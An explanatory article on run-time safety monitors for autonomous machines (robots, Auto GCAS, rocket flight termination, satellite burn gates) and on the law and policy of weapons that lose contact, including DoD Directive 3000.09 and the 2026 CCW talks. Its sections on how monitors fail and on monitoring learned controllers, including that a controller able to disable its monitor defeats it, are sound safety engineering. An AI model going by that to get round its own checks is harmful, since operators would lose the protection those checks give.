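Suppose a delivery robot approaches a wall at 6 metres per second and can slow down by 3 metres per second every second. The monitor checks ten times a second, and the brakes need another 0.2 seconds to respond, so *τ* is 0.3 seconds. The monitor has to act when the wall is 7.8 metres away. If it waited until the wall was 4 metres away, the robot would hit it at about 4.4 metres per second. At twice the speed, the monitor would have to act at 27.6 metres.

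For more complicated machines, designers can work out *C* before the mission or let the monitor simulate the backup manoeuvre on board. A set calculated in advance is quick to check, but designers usually have to make it smaller than necessary. A simulation adapts better to changed surroundings but becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs. In either case, the manoeuvre must end in a state the machine can maintain, such as a standstill for a robot, a circling path for an aeroplane or a safe orbit for a spacecraft.

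The backup can even be a program that sometimes fails to find a safe route. The monitor stores the last safe route it checked and permits a new command only if another safe route will exist afterwards. If the search fails, the machine follows the stored route.

### A fighter jet with an unconscious pilot

In May 2016 a student pilot fainted over Arizona while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft saw the dive and radioed the pilot three times to recover. The radio link worked, but the unconscious pilot could not respond. At about the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) levelled the wings and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

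Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored terrain map. It takes over when that path, plus a safety margin, would touch the ground. On the F-16 it has only one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull-up, which pilots already know from training.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. This order makes sense because pilots can turn the system off, and one told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make them do so. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided that Auto GCAS should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remain before a recovery would just scrape the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by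 then.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the automatic ground collision avoidance system has saved 12 jets and 13 pilots since late 2014. Two US Air Force Research Laboratory pages give lower totals, probably because they are older. The laboratory's news on aviation safety lists 10 jets and 11 pilots, with the latest save in July 2020, and its *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 jets and 12 pilots. The second page also claims that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

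The saves are better evidence than the 98%, because they happened on real flights. But some of these pilots might have recovered without the system. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that in December 2025 a Taiwanese pilot fainted in an F-16 without Auto GCAS and fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000, then woke after repeated calls from another pilot and landed safely. Even if a few of the saved pilots would have recovered anyway, the system interferes little with their flying, since it hardly ever acts before an alert pilot would.

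More air forces are adopting Auto GCAS. The US Navy plans to install it on two types of jet, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel plans to install it on its F-16s. Taiwan expects to equip all its F-16Vs by the end of 2028, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026).

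In an uncrewed machine, only the operator should be able to turn off the monitor. Pilots can turn off Auto GCAS, which helped them trust it, and a pilot can judge when the system is wrong. In an uncrewed machine, the main controller takes the pilot's place, and a monitor can't protect against a controller that can turn it off.

### Rockets that destroy themselves

A rocket that veers off course can threaten a town within seconds. For decades, a safety officer on the ground watched each launch and could destroy the rocket by radio. In *autonomous flight termination*, a computer on board decides whether to destroy it. SpaceX first relied on such a system for its Falcon 9 rocket in February 2017.

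The computer uses satellite navigation and motion sensors to calculate the *impact point*, where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped at that moment. It then applies rules that safety staff wrote for the flight. These are the usual types:

| Rule | Condition for destroying the rocket | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The impact point crosses a forbidden line | Protect towns and other occupied areas |
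| Threshold | Speed, height or another value leaves its permitted range | Stop a rocket that is performing badly |
| Crossing | The impact point fails to pass between two set points | Allow flight over land only on the correct course |
| Data loss | The computer has had no valid position for too long | Stop a rocket whose position is unknown |

The last rule is a timeout, which safety staff set by calculating how soon the rocket could endanger a protected area from its last known position. Losing the radio link to the ground does not start this timer, so jamming that link cannot destroy a rocket that is on course.

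SpaceX's Starship triggered its onboard termination system on its first full flight, on 20 April 2023. According to the company, fires in the booster cut the connection to the main flight computer, and the rocket began to tumble. The termination system detected this and fired all its explosive charges, but the rocket did not break up immediately. Elon Musk, the company's head, put the delay at about 40 seconds.

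The monitor had correctly fired the charges without the main computer, but they were too weak to break up the rocket promptly. SpaceX later improved the system and requalified it. A rocket travelling at 500 metres per second covers 20 kilometres if it takes 40 seconds to break up. If safety staff assume that it breaks up at once, they will draw the boundary 20 kilometres too close to the people it protects. Similarly, a robot's monitor would brake too late if it didn't allow for the delay in the brakes.

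On a flight in January 2025, the ground lost contact with Starship's upper stage before the stage had met any condition for termination. SpaceX reported that the termination system later triggered automatically and that the stage broke up as quickly as expected, about three minutes after the last contact. Debris fell around the Turks and Caicos Islands, and air traffic controllers diverted aircraft. Termination limits where a rocket can go, but the debris still falls, so the area below must be clear.

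### A gate before an irreversible action

A continuous monitor suits dangers such as collisions. For a single irreversible action, designers can add a *gate*, a set of checks that the machine must pass before starting the action.

Suppose an old satellite is due to fire its engine one last time and fall into an empty part of the South Pacific. Its operators have approved the plan, but contact fails. The burn cannot be undone, though the satellite can safely wait for some weeks. The gate could work as follows:

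1. **Valid authority.** The gate confirms that the plan came from the operators and that their permission will not expire before the burn ends.
2. **Fresh and independent measurements.** Two instruments that share no parts must agree on the satellite's position, and both readings must be recent. The clock needs a separate check, because an error of one minute would move the landing area by about 450 kilometres.
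3. **A health check.** The satellite tests its battery, tank pressure and valves. It also turns to the burn direction and back, which shows that it can point the engine correctly.
4. **A last attempt at contact.** It transmits its intention and the planned time on every working radio, then listens long enough for people to read the message, decide and reply.
5. **A holding period.** If waiting is safe, the satellite lets several opportunities pass, up to a date that the operators set in advance. It then repeats the first four steps, because their results are out of date.
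6. **Commitment with a record.** The gate first writes its reasons and the starting time into memory that survives a restart, and transmits them. Only then does it connect power to the engine valves.

The program that plans an engine burn should be able to request the burn but not connect the power for it. A record written before the burn helps operators understand what happened when they regain contact, and keeps a restarted computer from repeating the burn.

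*Autonomous Robot Control via Autonomy Levels* (Bush and Wang, 2017) proposes a related check for disaster-relief convoys. The software compares each plan with the risk the operator has accepted. If a plan fails this check, the system can request another, send scout drones to measure the uncertain part of the route, or ask a person. A satellite out of contact cannot ask a person, so its operators need to provide alternative plans and spare instruments.

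Each check can also block an action that should go ahead. If five checks each wrongly reject 2% of good attempts, independently, together they block about one good attempt in ten. The satellite then loses a day, but a probe about to enter orbit would lose its mission, so its checks should be completed well before arrival.

When a check fails and waiting is dangerous, the response should depend on which check it was.

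| Failed check | Response when the machine cannot wait |
|---|---|
| Authority | Do not take the action; use only the steps approved for reaching a safe state |
| Measurements | Choose an action that is acceptable whichever reading is correct |
| Health | Switch to spare equipment, or compare the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing |
| Contact | Go ahead if the other checks have passed |

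Suppose the satellite's orbit has dropped so far that it will soon fall on its own. An uncontrolled fall has a 1 in 2,000 chance of injuring somebody, and a complete burn reduces this to 1 in 100,000. If the engine stops early, however, the wreckage may come down over land, and the chance of injury rises to 1 in 1,000. Going by the health check, the engine has a 1 in 5 chance of stopping early. The risk of trying the burn is then about 1 in 4,800, less than half the risk of doing nothing. The satellite should try the burn unless an early stop is at least about as likely as a complete burn.

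A month earlier, the gate should have rejected the same engine, because the operators might have returned and found a better solution. Operators should therefore approve two limits in advance, a strict one for when the satellite can still wait and a looser one for when it no longer can.

### How safeguards fail

A monitor gives its full protection only if it fails independently of the controller. Suppose a controller issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one such command in 1,000. If the two fail independently, an accident should occur once in a million hours. But if 5% of the dangerous commands result from a fault that also disables the monitor, accidents occur about once in 20,000 hours. Perfecting the monitor's software would hardly lower that rate, because the shared fault would still disable the monitor.

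Sensors are the part that a monitor most often shares with the system it checks. A monitor that had used the same tilt estimate as Schiaparelli's landing software would have accepted the release of the parachute. Auto GCAS has a similar problem, because a failed navigation sensor could make it roll a jet upside down and pull towards the ground. It therefore tests its data sources and does not act if one has failed. This is reasonable when the pilot is alert, but it leaves an unconscious pilot unprotected. An uncrewed machine that loses its monitor should operate more cautiously, for example by slowing down or turning back.

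Shared computers and power supplies cause the same difficulty. An F-16V disappeared off Taiwan in January 2026, and the air force said that a computer failure could have caused the crash. Public debate centred on the jet's lack of Auto GCAS. A former instructor, Huang Yang-te, told NOWnews that the system might not have helped, because it cannot act without data from the mission computer. *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea* (Cohen, 2024) describes the crash of an American F-16C that had partly lost power. A monitor on the same circuit as the equipment it checks may stop working when that equipment fails. It needs its own battery or a design in which losing power is safe, as with mines that become inactive when their batteries run down.

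A monitor that acts without cause can do nearly as much harm as one that fails to act. Bajwa's *Leverage Points for Systems Health Management of Autonomous Systems* reports that sensor noise put NASA's Kepler space telescope into safe mode several times. The usual remedy is a *persistence* limit, which requires a reading to stay abnormal for some time. If the delivery robot's monitor took ten readings a second and 1% of them were wrong, the robot would brake for no reason about 360 times an hour. If the monitor required three bad readings in a row, this would happen about once in 28 hours, provided the errors were independent. The two extra readings would take 0.2 seconds, which would mean starting to brake 1.2 metres earlier, at 9 metres from the wall.

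An abort path can stay broken for years because nobody uses it. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had a device on the sea floor that was supposed to cut the drill pipe and seal the well if it lost power, hydraulic pressure and communication with the rig. The rig exploded in April 2010, and oil escaped for almost three months. The US Chemical Safety Board later found wiring faults in both of the device's control units, as well as battery failures. It concluded that the blades had probably closed anyway, because a flat battery cancelled out one of the wiring faults. But the pipe had buckled and lay off centre, so the blades punctured it instead of sealing the well. Normal drilling had not revealed the wiring and battery faults because it never used the device's emergency function.

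Finally, a monitor can become unsafe while still working as designed. If the delivery robot's brakes wear until they slow it by only 2 metres per second every second, its monitor will still act 7.8 metres from the wall. The robot now needs 9 metres to stop after the brakes respond, but may have only 6, so it could hit the wall at about 3.5 metres per second. The monitor should measure how well the brakes work each time the robot uses them and update *b*. If it cannot, the designers should calculate the distance at which it acts using the weakest brakes they would allow in service.

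### Testing by fault injection

Testers can't wait for rare faults to happen, so they create them, which engineers call *fault injection*. They might freeze a sensor reading, cut the power to a computer or block a valve, and then check whether the safeguard responds correctly. Bajwa recommends injecting faults into a simulator so that tests can't damage the spacecraft. But a simulator reproduces only the connections its builders know about, so a shared cable they overlooked may show up only when somebody cuts power to the real machine on a test stand.

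For crewed spacecraft, NASA advises that tests run every line of safety-critical code and show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. A gate with six yes-or-no conditions has 64 combinations, but seven tests can meet this standard. All six conditions hold in one test, and a different one fails in each of the others. These tests reveal little about timing problems, such as a sensor that fails between its check and the burn, so testers have to look for those separately. NASA also wants independent reviewers to check the software and the flight operations team to take part in simulations.

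The number of successful tests limits the reliability engineers can claim for a safeguard. If it handles *n* randomly chosen faults without an error, its failure rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A claim of 1 failure in 1,000 therefore requires about 3,000 such tests, and it covers only the kinds of fault tested. Mathematical proof can support stronger claims about simple parts. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) divides a system into components, each with stated guarantees that hold as long as neighbouring components meet theirs. Engineers can then verify one component at a time, but the proof no longer applies if a worn brake or a broken wire makes an assumption false.

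Safeguards also need tests in service, because a dormant one can fail unnoticed. If a monitor fails silently once in ten years on average and its operators test it once a year, it will be out of order about 5% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4%. A machine out of contact has to run these tests itself and report the results when contact returns. It can test a valve or a brake, but not an explosive charge, so designers have to test other charges from the same batch before launch.

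### Monitors for learned controllers

Engineers can rarely prove how a neural network will behave, which makes run-time assurance more attractive. The main difficulty is finding *C*. If the designers make it too large, the backup may take over too late. If they make it too small, the backup keeps interrupting the network when it is working well, so the operator gains little from the network.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to enlarge *C* without slowing the monitor down. They do the hard calculations before the mission, separately for different conditions. On board, the monitor selects the results that fit the current situation. It can also choose among several backup controllers, since one may be able to recover from a state that another cannot.

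The method was tested in simulations and on a real wheeled robot following a path. The robot's main controller was a network trained to imitate examples. The robot stayed within its safety limits despite injected faults, and the monitor also protected it from the network's mistakes. A decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, less than a tenth of the time between commands. The result is promising for small, slow machines whose motion engineers can describe in a few equations, but it is much weaker evidence for a car in traffic, where the greatest uncertainty is what other people will do.

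Jäger and colleagues also explain why they did not use some alternatives. A *safety filter* makes the smallest change to a command that keeps it safe, which interrupts the mission less than a full switch. But it has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and for some machines it may not find an answer in time. Another method blends the two controllers' commands. If the main controller steers left around a tree and the backup steers right, the average of the two can lead straight into the tree.

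All these monitors check whether the machine is safe, but a safe command can still ruin the mission. A driverless car may take a safe detour that leaves it with too little charge to reach its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a check on whether the car could still pass its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its budget after carrying out a command. When the two checks conflict, the safety monitor should normally take precedence, because a failed delivery does less harm than a collision. During a critical event such as a capture burn, the mission check takes precedence instead.

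## Weapons that have lost contact

When the machine is a weapon, finishing the mission usually means destroying something or killing someone, and the people at risk never agreed to it. If an attacking drone stands down, its owner normally loses one drone and one chance to attack, whereas a probe that stops its capture burn loses its mission for good. Governments have nevertheless used weapons that act without contact for well over a century. They agreed on the first rule for such weapons in 1907, after sea mines had killed people who had no part in the fighting.

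### Mines that must become harmless

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 both navies laid contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Many drifted away and continued to sink ships after the war. China, which had stayed neutral, told the 1907 peace conference at The Hague that mines had killed 500 to 600 of its citizens. The conference adopted Hague Convention VIII, whose first article contains three rules:

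- Nobody may lay an unanchored contact mine unless it becomes harmless within an hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it.
- An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring.
- A torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its target.

These rules are early forms of expiry. In a current of 2 knots, a mine drifts less than 4 kilometres in an hour, so the crew that lays it can judge which ships it might meet. Nobody could judge that for a mine that stayed live for a month. The torpedo rule limits targets instead of time, so a torpedo that misses one ship must not go on to sink another.

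The Convention has large gaps. It sets no fixed time limit for anchored mines. Countries need only do their utmost to make these mines harmless after a while and to warn shipping if they stop watching them. It covers only mines that explode on contact, not the magnetic and acoustic mines that navies developed later. It also applies only if every country in a war has joined, and Russia never signed.

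Amended Protocol II set more exact limits on land mines in 1996. It is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. The strictest limits apply to anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, because the army using them usually cannot fence the area. Each of these mines must have a *self-destruction* mechanism, which blows it up after a set time, and a *self-deactivation* mechanism, which makes it inoperable when a part it needs, such as a battery, runs out for good.

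| Time after laying | Requirement | Mines that may still work, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | At most 10% have failed to self-destruct | 1,000 |
| 120 days | At most 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine | 10 |

If self-destruction only just meets its limit, the backup must not fail in more than one in every hundred of the remaining mines. A battery suits this purpose because the fuse stops working when the battery goes flat, even if the flat battery has also disabled the self-destruction circuit. However, a deactivated mine still contains explosive, so clearance teams have to treat it as live.

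An army that lays anti-personnel mines by hand can leave out both mechanisms if it marks and fences the area and has soldiers monitor it. If enemy action forces those soldiers out, the Protocol excuses the army from these duties until it regains control. Mines without the mechanisms can therefore stay active after the army has lost the area, which is when the mechanisms would be most useful. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the Protocol requires the mechanisms only to the extent feasible and gives no figures.

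Even a mine that meets every limit cannot distinguish a soldier from a child during its first 30 days. Most countries have since banned anti-personnel mines by joining the Ottawa Treaty of 1997, although several countries bordering Russia have left it. An expiry limits how long a weapon can do harm but does not affect whom it harms while it is active, so newer rules also cover who selects the target.

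### The American directive

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), classifies weapons by who selects the target. An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets by itself. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though it may track them, steer itself and decide when to fire.

The 2012 text required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications failed or deteriorated, the weapon would not select and attack a target that no authorised operator had chosen. It could still finish an attack on a target that an operator had chosen before the link failed.

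The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the earlier version, does not contain this rule. The table compares the two texts.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon without contact | Must not attack targets that no operator selected | No separate rule |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Weapon cannot stay within the limits | End the attack, or *seek* an operator's input before continuing | End the attack, or *obtain* an operator's input before continuing |
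| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Protect crewed bases and vehicles; may not target people | May target only objects; may also protect uncrewed vehicles |
| Waiver for urgent need | Cannot remove the legal review | Clause has no such exception, but another paragraph requires legal reviews |

Dropping the rule had a limited effect. A drone designed to look for its own targets when an enemy jams it has an autonomous mode under the 2023 definitions, so three senior officials must approve it before development and three before it enters service. The 2012 text required a similar review for such a drone. But the directive no longer explicitly requires designers to prevent this behaviour. The 2023 definition depends on what a weapon is *intended* to do, so one that attacks an unselected target because of a software fault still counts as semi-autonomous. Only the general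 duty to minimise failures covers that case, although the directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure.

The change from "seek" to "obtain" matters more for a weapon out of contact. A jammed drone that requested instructions and received no reply had arguably met the older requirement to seek an operator's input. Under the newer wording, it must end the attack because it has not obtained permission to continue.

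Limits on area help only if the weapon can determine its position. An enemy who jams the radio link often jams satellite navigation too, and a drone without a position fix cannot detect whether it has left its permitted area. It should then act as if it has left, or rely on a short time limit measured by its own clock. The directive leaves this choice to designers.

Supervised defensive weapons, which can fire by themselves at incoming missiles, for example, while an operator watches and can stop them, raise a different difficulty. The 2023 text allows such a weapon to stand some distance from the base it protects, which makes the operator's control depend on a network. It also requires that operators be able to intervene even when the system fails. Under a strict reading of that requirement, a weapon whose link is cut must stop or have a second link. But this kind of weapon has the best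 case of any the directive covers for continuing without contact, because stopping may let a missile hit the base and an incoming missile has nobody on board.

Human Rights Watch, in a review written with a Harvard Law School clinic, welcomed the new limit on area but found much of the 2023 text inadequate. It objected, among other things, that the definition of an unintended engagement had changed from force that damages the wrong people or objects to force used against them. This is only partly right, because the new definition also includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war allows. The review's complaint about secrecy is stronger. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, and in 2023 an official declined to discuss individual weapons. Outsiders therefore cannot check how the Pentagon classifies a drone that could operate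 either way.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Pentagon must now report to Congress every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and must notify Congress of waivers. The primer also notes that, contrary to many news reports, American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

### The update ordered in June 2026

Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported on 8 June that the president had told the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster. His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The deadline was therefore 6 September at the latest.

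It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text. In July, Just Security's article treated the update as pending. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, describes plans for a new military command for uncrewed systems but does not mention the directive. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days, but the notice need not be public. The 2023 text is the latest whose contents are publicly known.

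*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes an unpublished revision of American targeting doctrine that officials approved in April 2026. The revision anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, and suggests that the speed of war may eventually require complete autonomy. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a person is always involved in critical decisions. This reply is compatible with the revision because it describes the Pentagon's current AI rather than future systems.

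The shift would matter a great deal when contact fails. A broken link prevents new attacks if a person has to start each one, but if AI starts them and a person can only object, the person can no longer do so and the attacks continue, unless the weapon needs a working link to fire.

### Target lock and area search

In Ukraine both armies jam radio links heavily, so a small attack drone may lose contact just before it reaches its target. One response is *target lock*, in which the operator selects a target on the screen and software follows it and can complete the attack if the link fails. Under both versions of the American directive, such a drone is semi-autonomous.

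In an *area search*, the operator specifies a place and a kind of target, and the software decides which object to attack. News reports often call both methods autonomous because both can work without a radio link. They differ in how much the operator knew about the object the drone hits, and how recent that knowledge was.

Suppose civilians come near a military vehicle at random times, once an hour on average, and the vehicle can drive at 30 kilometres per hour in any direction. The table shows how quickly an operator's last observation goes out of date.

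| Time since the operator saw the target | Chance that civilians have come near | Area the vehicle could have reached |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.6% | 0.09 square kilometres |
| 20 minutes | 28% | 314 square kilometres |
| 2 hours | 86% | 11,300 square kilometres |

Just Security gives an example that belongs in the middle row. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. May the drones search for the tanks one by one?

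The directive lets an operator select a specific target group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as a model of tank. It does not cover a group that breaks up during the attack. A drone can seldom tell which tanks of the same model belonged to the original formation, so in practice it would be searching for the class. The drone should therefore attack only if an operator selects the targets again.

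The directive also counts some missiles as semi-autonomous even though they find their target only after launch. Their users must follow procedures that make it likely that only the selected targets will be in view when the missile's sensor turns on. That expectation is reasonable for a short flight towards an isolated warship, but the longer the missile flies, the more likely it is that a different ship has moved into view.

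A drone can also switch methods in flight. If smoke hides the locked vehicle and the software selects the most similar object nearby, the drone has begun to search. To attack only the target the operator chose, it would have to end the attack when it loses the lock, as the 1907 rule required of a torpedo that missed.

A drone that aborts its attack still carries explosives. Flying home, as civilian drones usually do when they lose contact, would bring a live warhead back to its crew, and landing elsewhere would leave the warhead where a passer-by might find it. If the drone can reliably disarm itself, landing on empty ground is usually the least harmful option.

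### What soldiers and makers claim

Ukrainian developers and military units have claimed that target lock raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. A 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, repeated these figures. At the midpoints of these ranges, an army would need an average of about 1.3 drones per hit instead of nearly seven. An improvement is plausible, because jamming causes many misses. But the figures come largely from people who make or use the equipment, and hit rates would vary with the distance, the target and the strength of the jamming. The figures also measure only whether a drone hit the target its operator selected, not whether the operator selected the right one.

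Accounts of particular weapons vary in how much they establish. All the examples in the table come from Just Security.

| Weapon or operation | What the account describes | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600, an American attack drone | Earlier versions could pursue a selected target after losing the link | Operators still flew them until the final dive |
| Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025 | Operators chose the final targets; drones could adjust their course without a signal | Software could also identify and rank targets, so its influence on the choice is hard to judge |
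| V2U, a Russian attack drone | It can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator | The description comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which is on the other side of the war |
| Kargu-2, a Turkish drone used in Libya | A UN report described attacks that needed no data link | Its maker disputes that it was autonomous |

The dispute about the Kargu-2 shows that the absence of a data link is not enough to establish whether a drone chose its own target. A drone needs no link to follow a target that its operator selected or to hunt for any truck on a road. To tell which it was doing, an investigator would have to know what the operator entered before contact ended.

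The public rarely learns whether a person chose a drone's target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public sources do not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. A video of a strike looks much the same either way. Wreckage may show that a drone had a camera and a fast processor, but not whether a person chose the target. The drone's own records could settle the question, if they survived and its owner released them. There is good evidence that drones can complete attacks on targets chosen by people, but much weaker evidence that drones in Ukraine routinely search for and attack people by themselves.

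In RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, Ukrainian experts say operators increasingly assign a task to a group of drones instead of flying each one. Manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without operators, while people continue to decide whether to strike. These companies have products to sell, and their forecast does not explain how people would keep control of that decision under heavy jamming.

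Some weapons keep a person involved mainly through procedure. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole attack by itself. The company's head said in 2023 that, in practice, an operator has to approve each attack. That procedure stops working when the drone loses contact with its operator. The drone then needs a gate like the one on a satellite's engine, which keeps the warhead unarmed unless there is a record that a person chose the target.

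### Civilians who arrive and soldiers who surrender

Suppose an operator locks a drone onto an army truck, and jamming cuts the link 15 seconds before impact. A bus full of civilians then stops beside the truck, or the truck's driver climbs out with raised hands. With a working link, the operator could have steered the drone away. Is the operator's earlier decision enough to make the attack lawful?

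The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage, and take feasible precautions. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, they must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The treaty also forbids attacking people who have clearly surrendered. The United States has not joined the treaty but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

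Supporters of these weapons reply that the law binds people and does not require a weapon to make legal judgements. On this view, a commander who had good reason at launch to expect a lawful attack does not break the law if a bus arrives later. They compare the weapon to an artillery shell, which its crew can't recall either. The legal scholars Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued in 2013 that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves, and that an attack's lawfulness depends on how people use them.

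Comparing an autonomous weapon that has lost contact to a shell is convincing for the last seconds of a target lock, but not for a long search. A shell flies for about a minute towards a point that the crew chose. When a drone chooses its target after an hour of searching, the commander may not know whom it will attack, or where. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, draws a similar contrast between a bullet, which follows a predictable path, and an autonomous weapon, which can be unpredictable.

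Critics can also argue that an attacker should not escape the duty to cancel an attack by using a weapon that prevents anyone from noticing a reason to cancel. Supporters can reply that the duty applies only when such a reason becomes apparent, which cannot happen if the operator sees nothing. But the same treaty requires attackers to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, as far as feasible. Where jamming is common, a commander can expect to lose contact and has to judge beforehand whether the attack would be acceptable if nobody could stop it. If the target is beside a busy road, the commander may have to wait or use a different weapon.

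Surrender is harder to plan for because it can happen in a second and recognising it depends on reading a person's intentions. Near Bakhmut in May 2023, a Russian soldier signalled to the operators of a Ukrainian attack drone that he wanted to give up. They spared him and led him to Ukrainian lines. A drone that had lost contact would have needed software that could understand his gestures. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, argued that machines lack the human understanding needed to interpret such behaviour.

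In 2015 the philosopher Robert Sparrow took a middle position, arguing that using a weapon that cannot recognise surrender may be ethical if its targets would have little time to surrender between launch and impact. He expected weapons that operate for long periods to remain controversial until they can recognise surrender reliably. His distinction fits existing practice, since nobody can surrender to a shell that is already in the air. But soldiers hunted for an hour by a drone that is out of contact with its operators have nobody to surrender to, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that protects people who surrender.

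The ICRC and Human Rights Watch go further than Sparrow and want to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC would also ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Human Rights Watch would ban weapons that by their nature select and attack targets without "meaningful human control", and require such control over all others. How these proposals would affect target lock depends on their wording. With target lock, the operator has selected the target, which is strong evidence of control, but cannot stop the attack once the link has failed. The case for banning area searches for people, who can surrender or turn out to be civilians, is much stronger than the case for banning a lock on a moving tank.

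The American government argued in a 2018 paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting can also hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. This could well be true of target lock, since a jammed drone with a live warhead and no guidance may come down anywhere. But civilians would usually be safer still if the drone disarmed itself over an empty field.

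Armies object that requiring drones to abort when they lose contact would let an enemy stop every attack with a jammer, and that their own soldiers may die if an attack fails. This objection is strong when the drone is seconds from hitting a tank that is firing at those soldiers. It is weaker when the drone would still have to search for a target, because the army can send another drone or wait until it regains contact.

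Software might reduce the risk if designers let it call off an attack but never choose a new target. Wrongly calling off an attack usually wastes one drone, a much smaller loss than the busload of people a mistaken attack may kill. If the software wrongly called off 10% of lawful attacks, an army would need about 11% more drones to carry out the same number. It would need still more once enemies learned to trigger refusals, for example by parking buses beside their guns. Even software that recognised only half of all buses or raised hands would prevent some deaths. But because it would miss the other half, it would not justify attacks where commanders expect civilians.

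An operator's earlier choice of target can justify completing an attack without contact if the operator chose a particular military object, saw it seconds before the link failed and had no reason to expect civilians. The weapon must also be unable to switch to another target. After 20 minutes without contact, the earlier choice is only a weak justification. Deciding to search a district for enemy soldiers does not count as choosing a target.

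### The review conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed these weapons under the CCW since 2014. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then proposed that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva begin them.

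The conference ended early on 21 November without starting treaty negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The 128 member countries decide by consensus, so one refusal is enough to block a decision. They agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. A group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be binding.

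Reports differ on which countries opposed binding rules. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* names the United States and Russia, and Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* adds Israel. RBC-Ukraine, citing the Guardian, reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, and that Ukraine and China were among the countries that supported a new protocol or were ready to support one. It also reports that American delegates sought a statement everyone could accept, while diplomats accused the Russians of deliberate delay. Some opponents considered existing law sufficient.

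RBC-Ukraine reported in September that the American and Russian delegations had removed, during drafting, a requirement for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike. If the final instrument also lacks this requirement, a drone that finds a target while jammed could attack under the new rules without any human decision about that target, though existing law would still apply.

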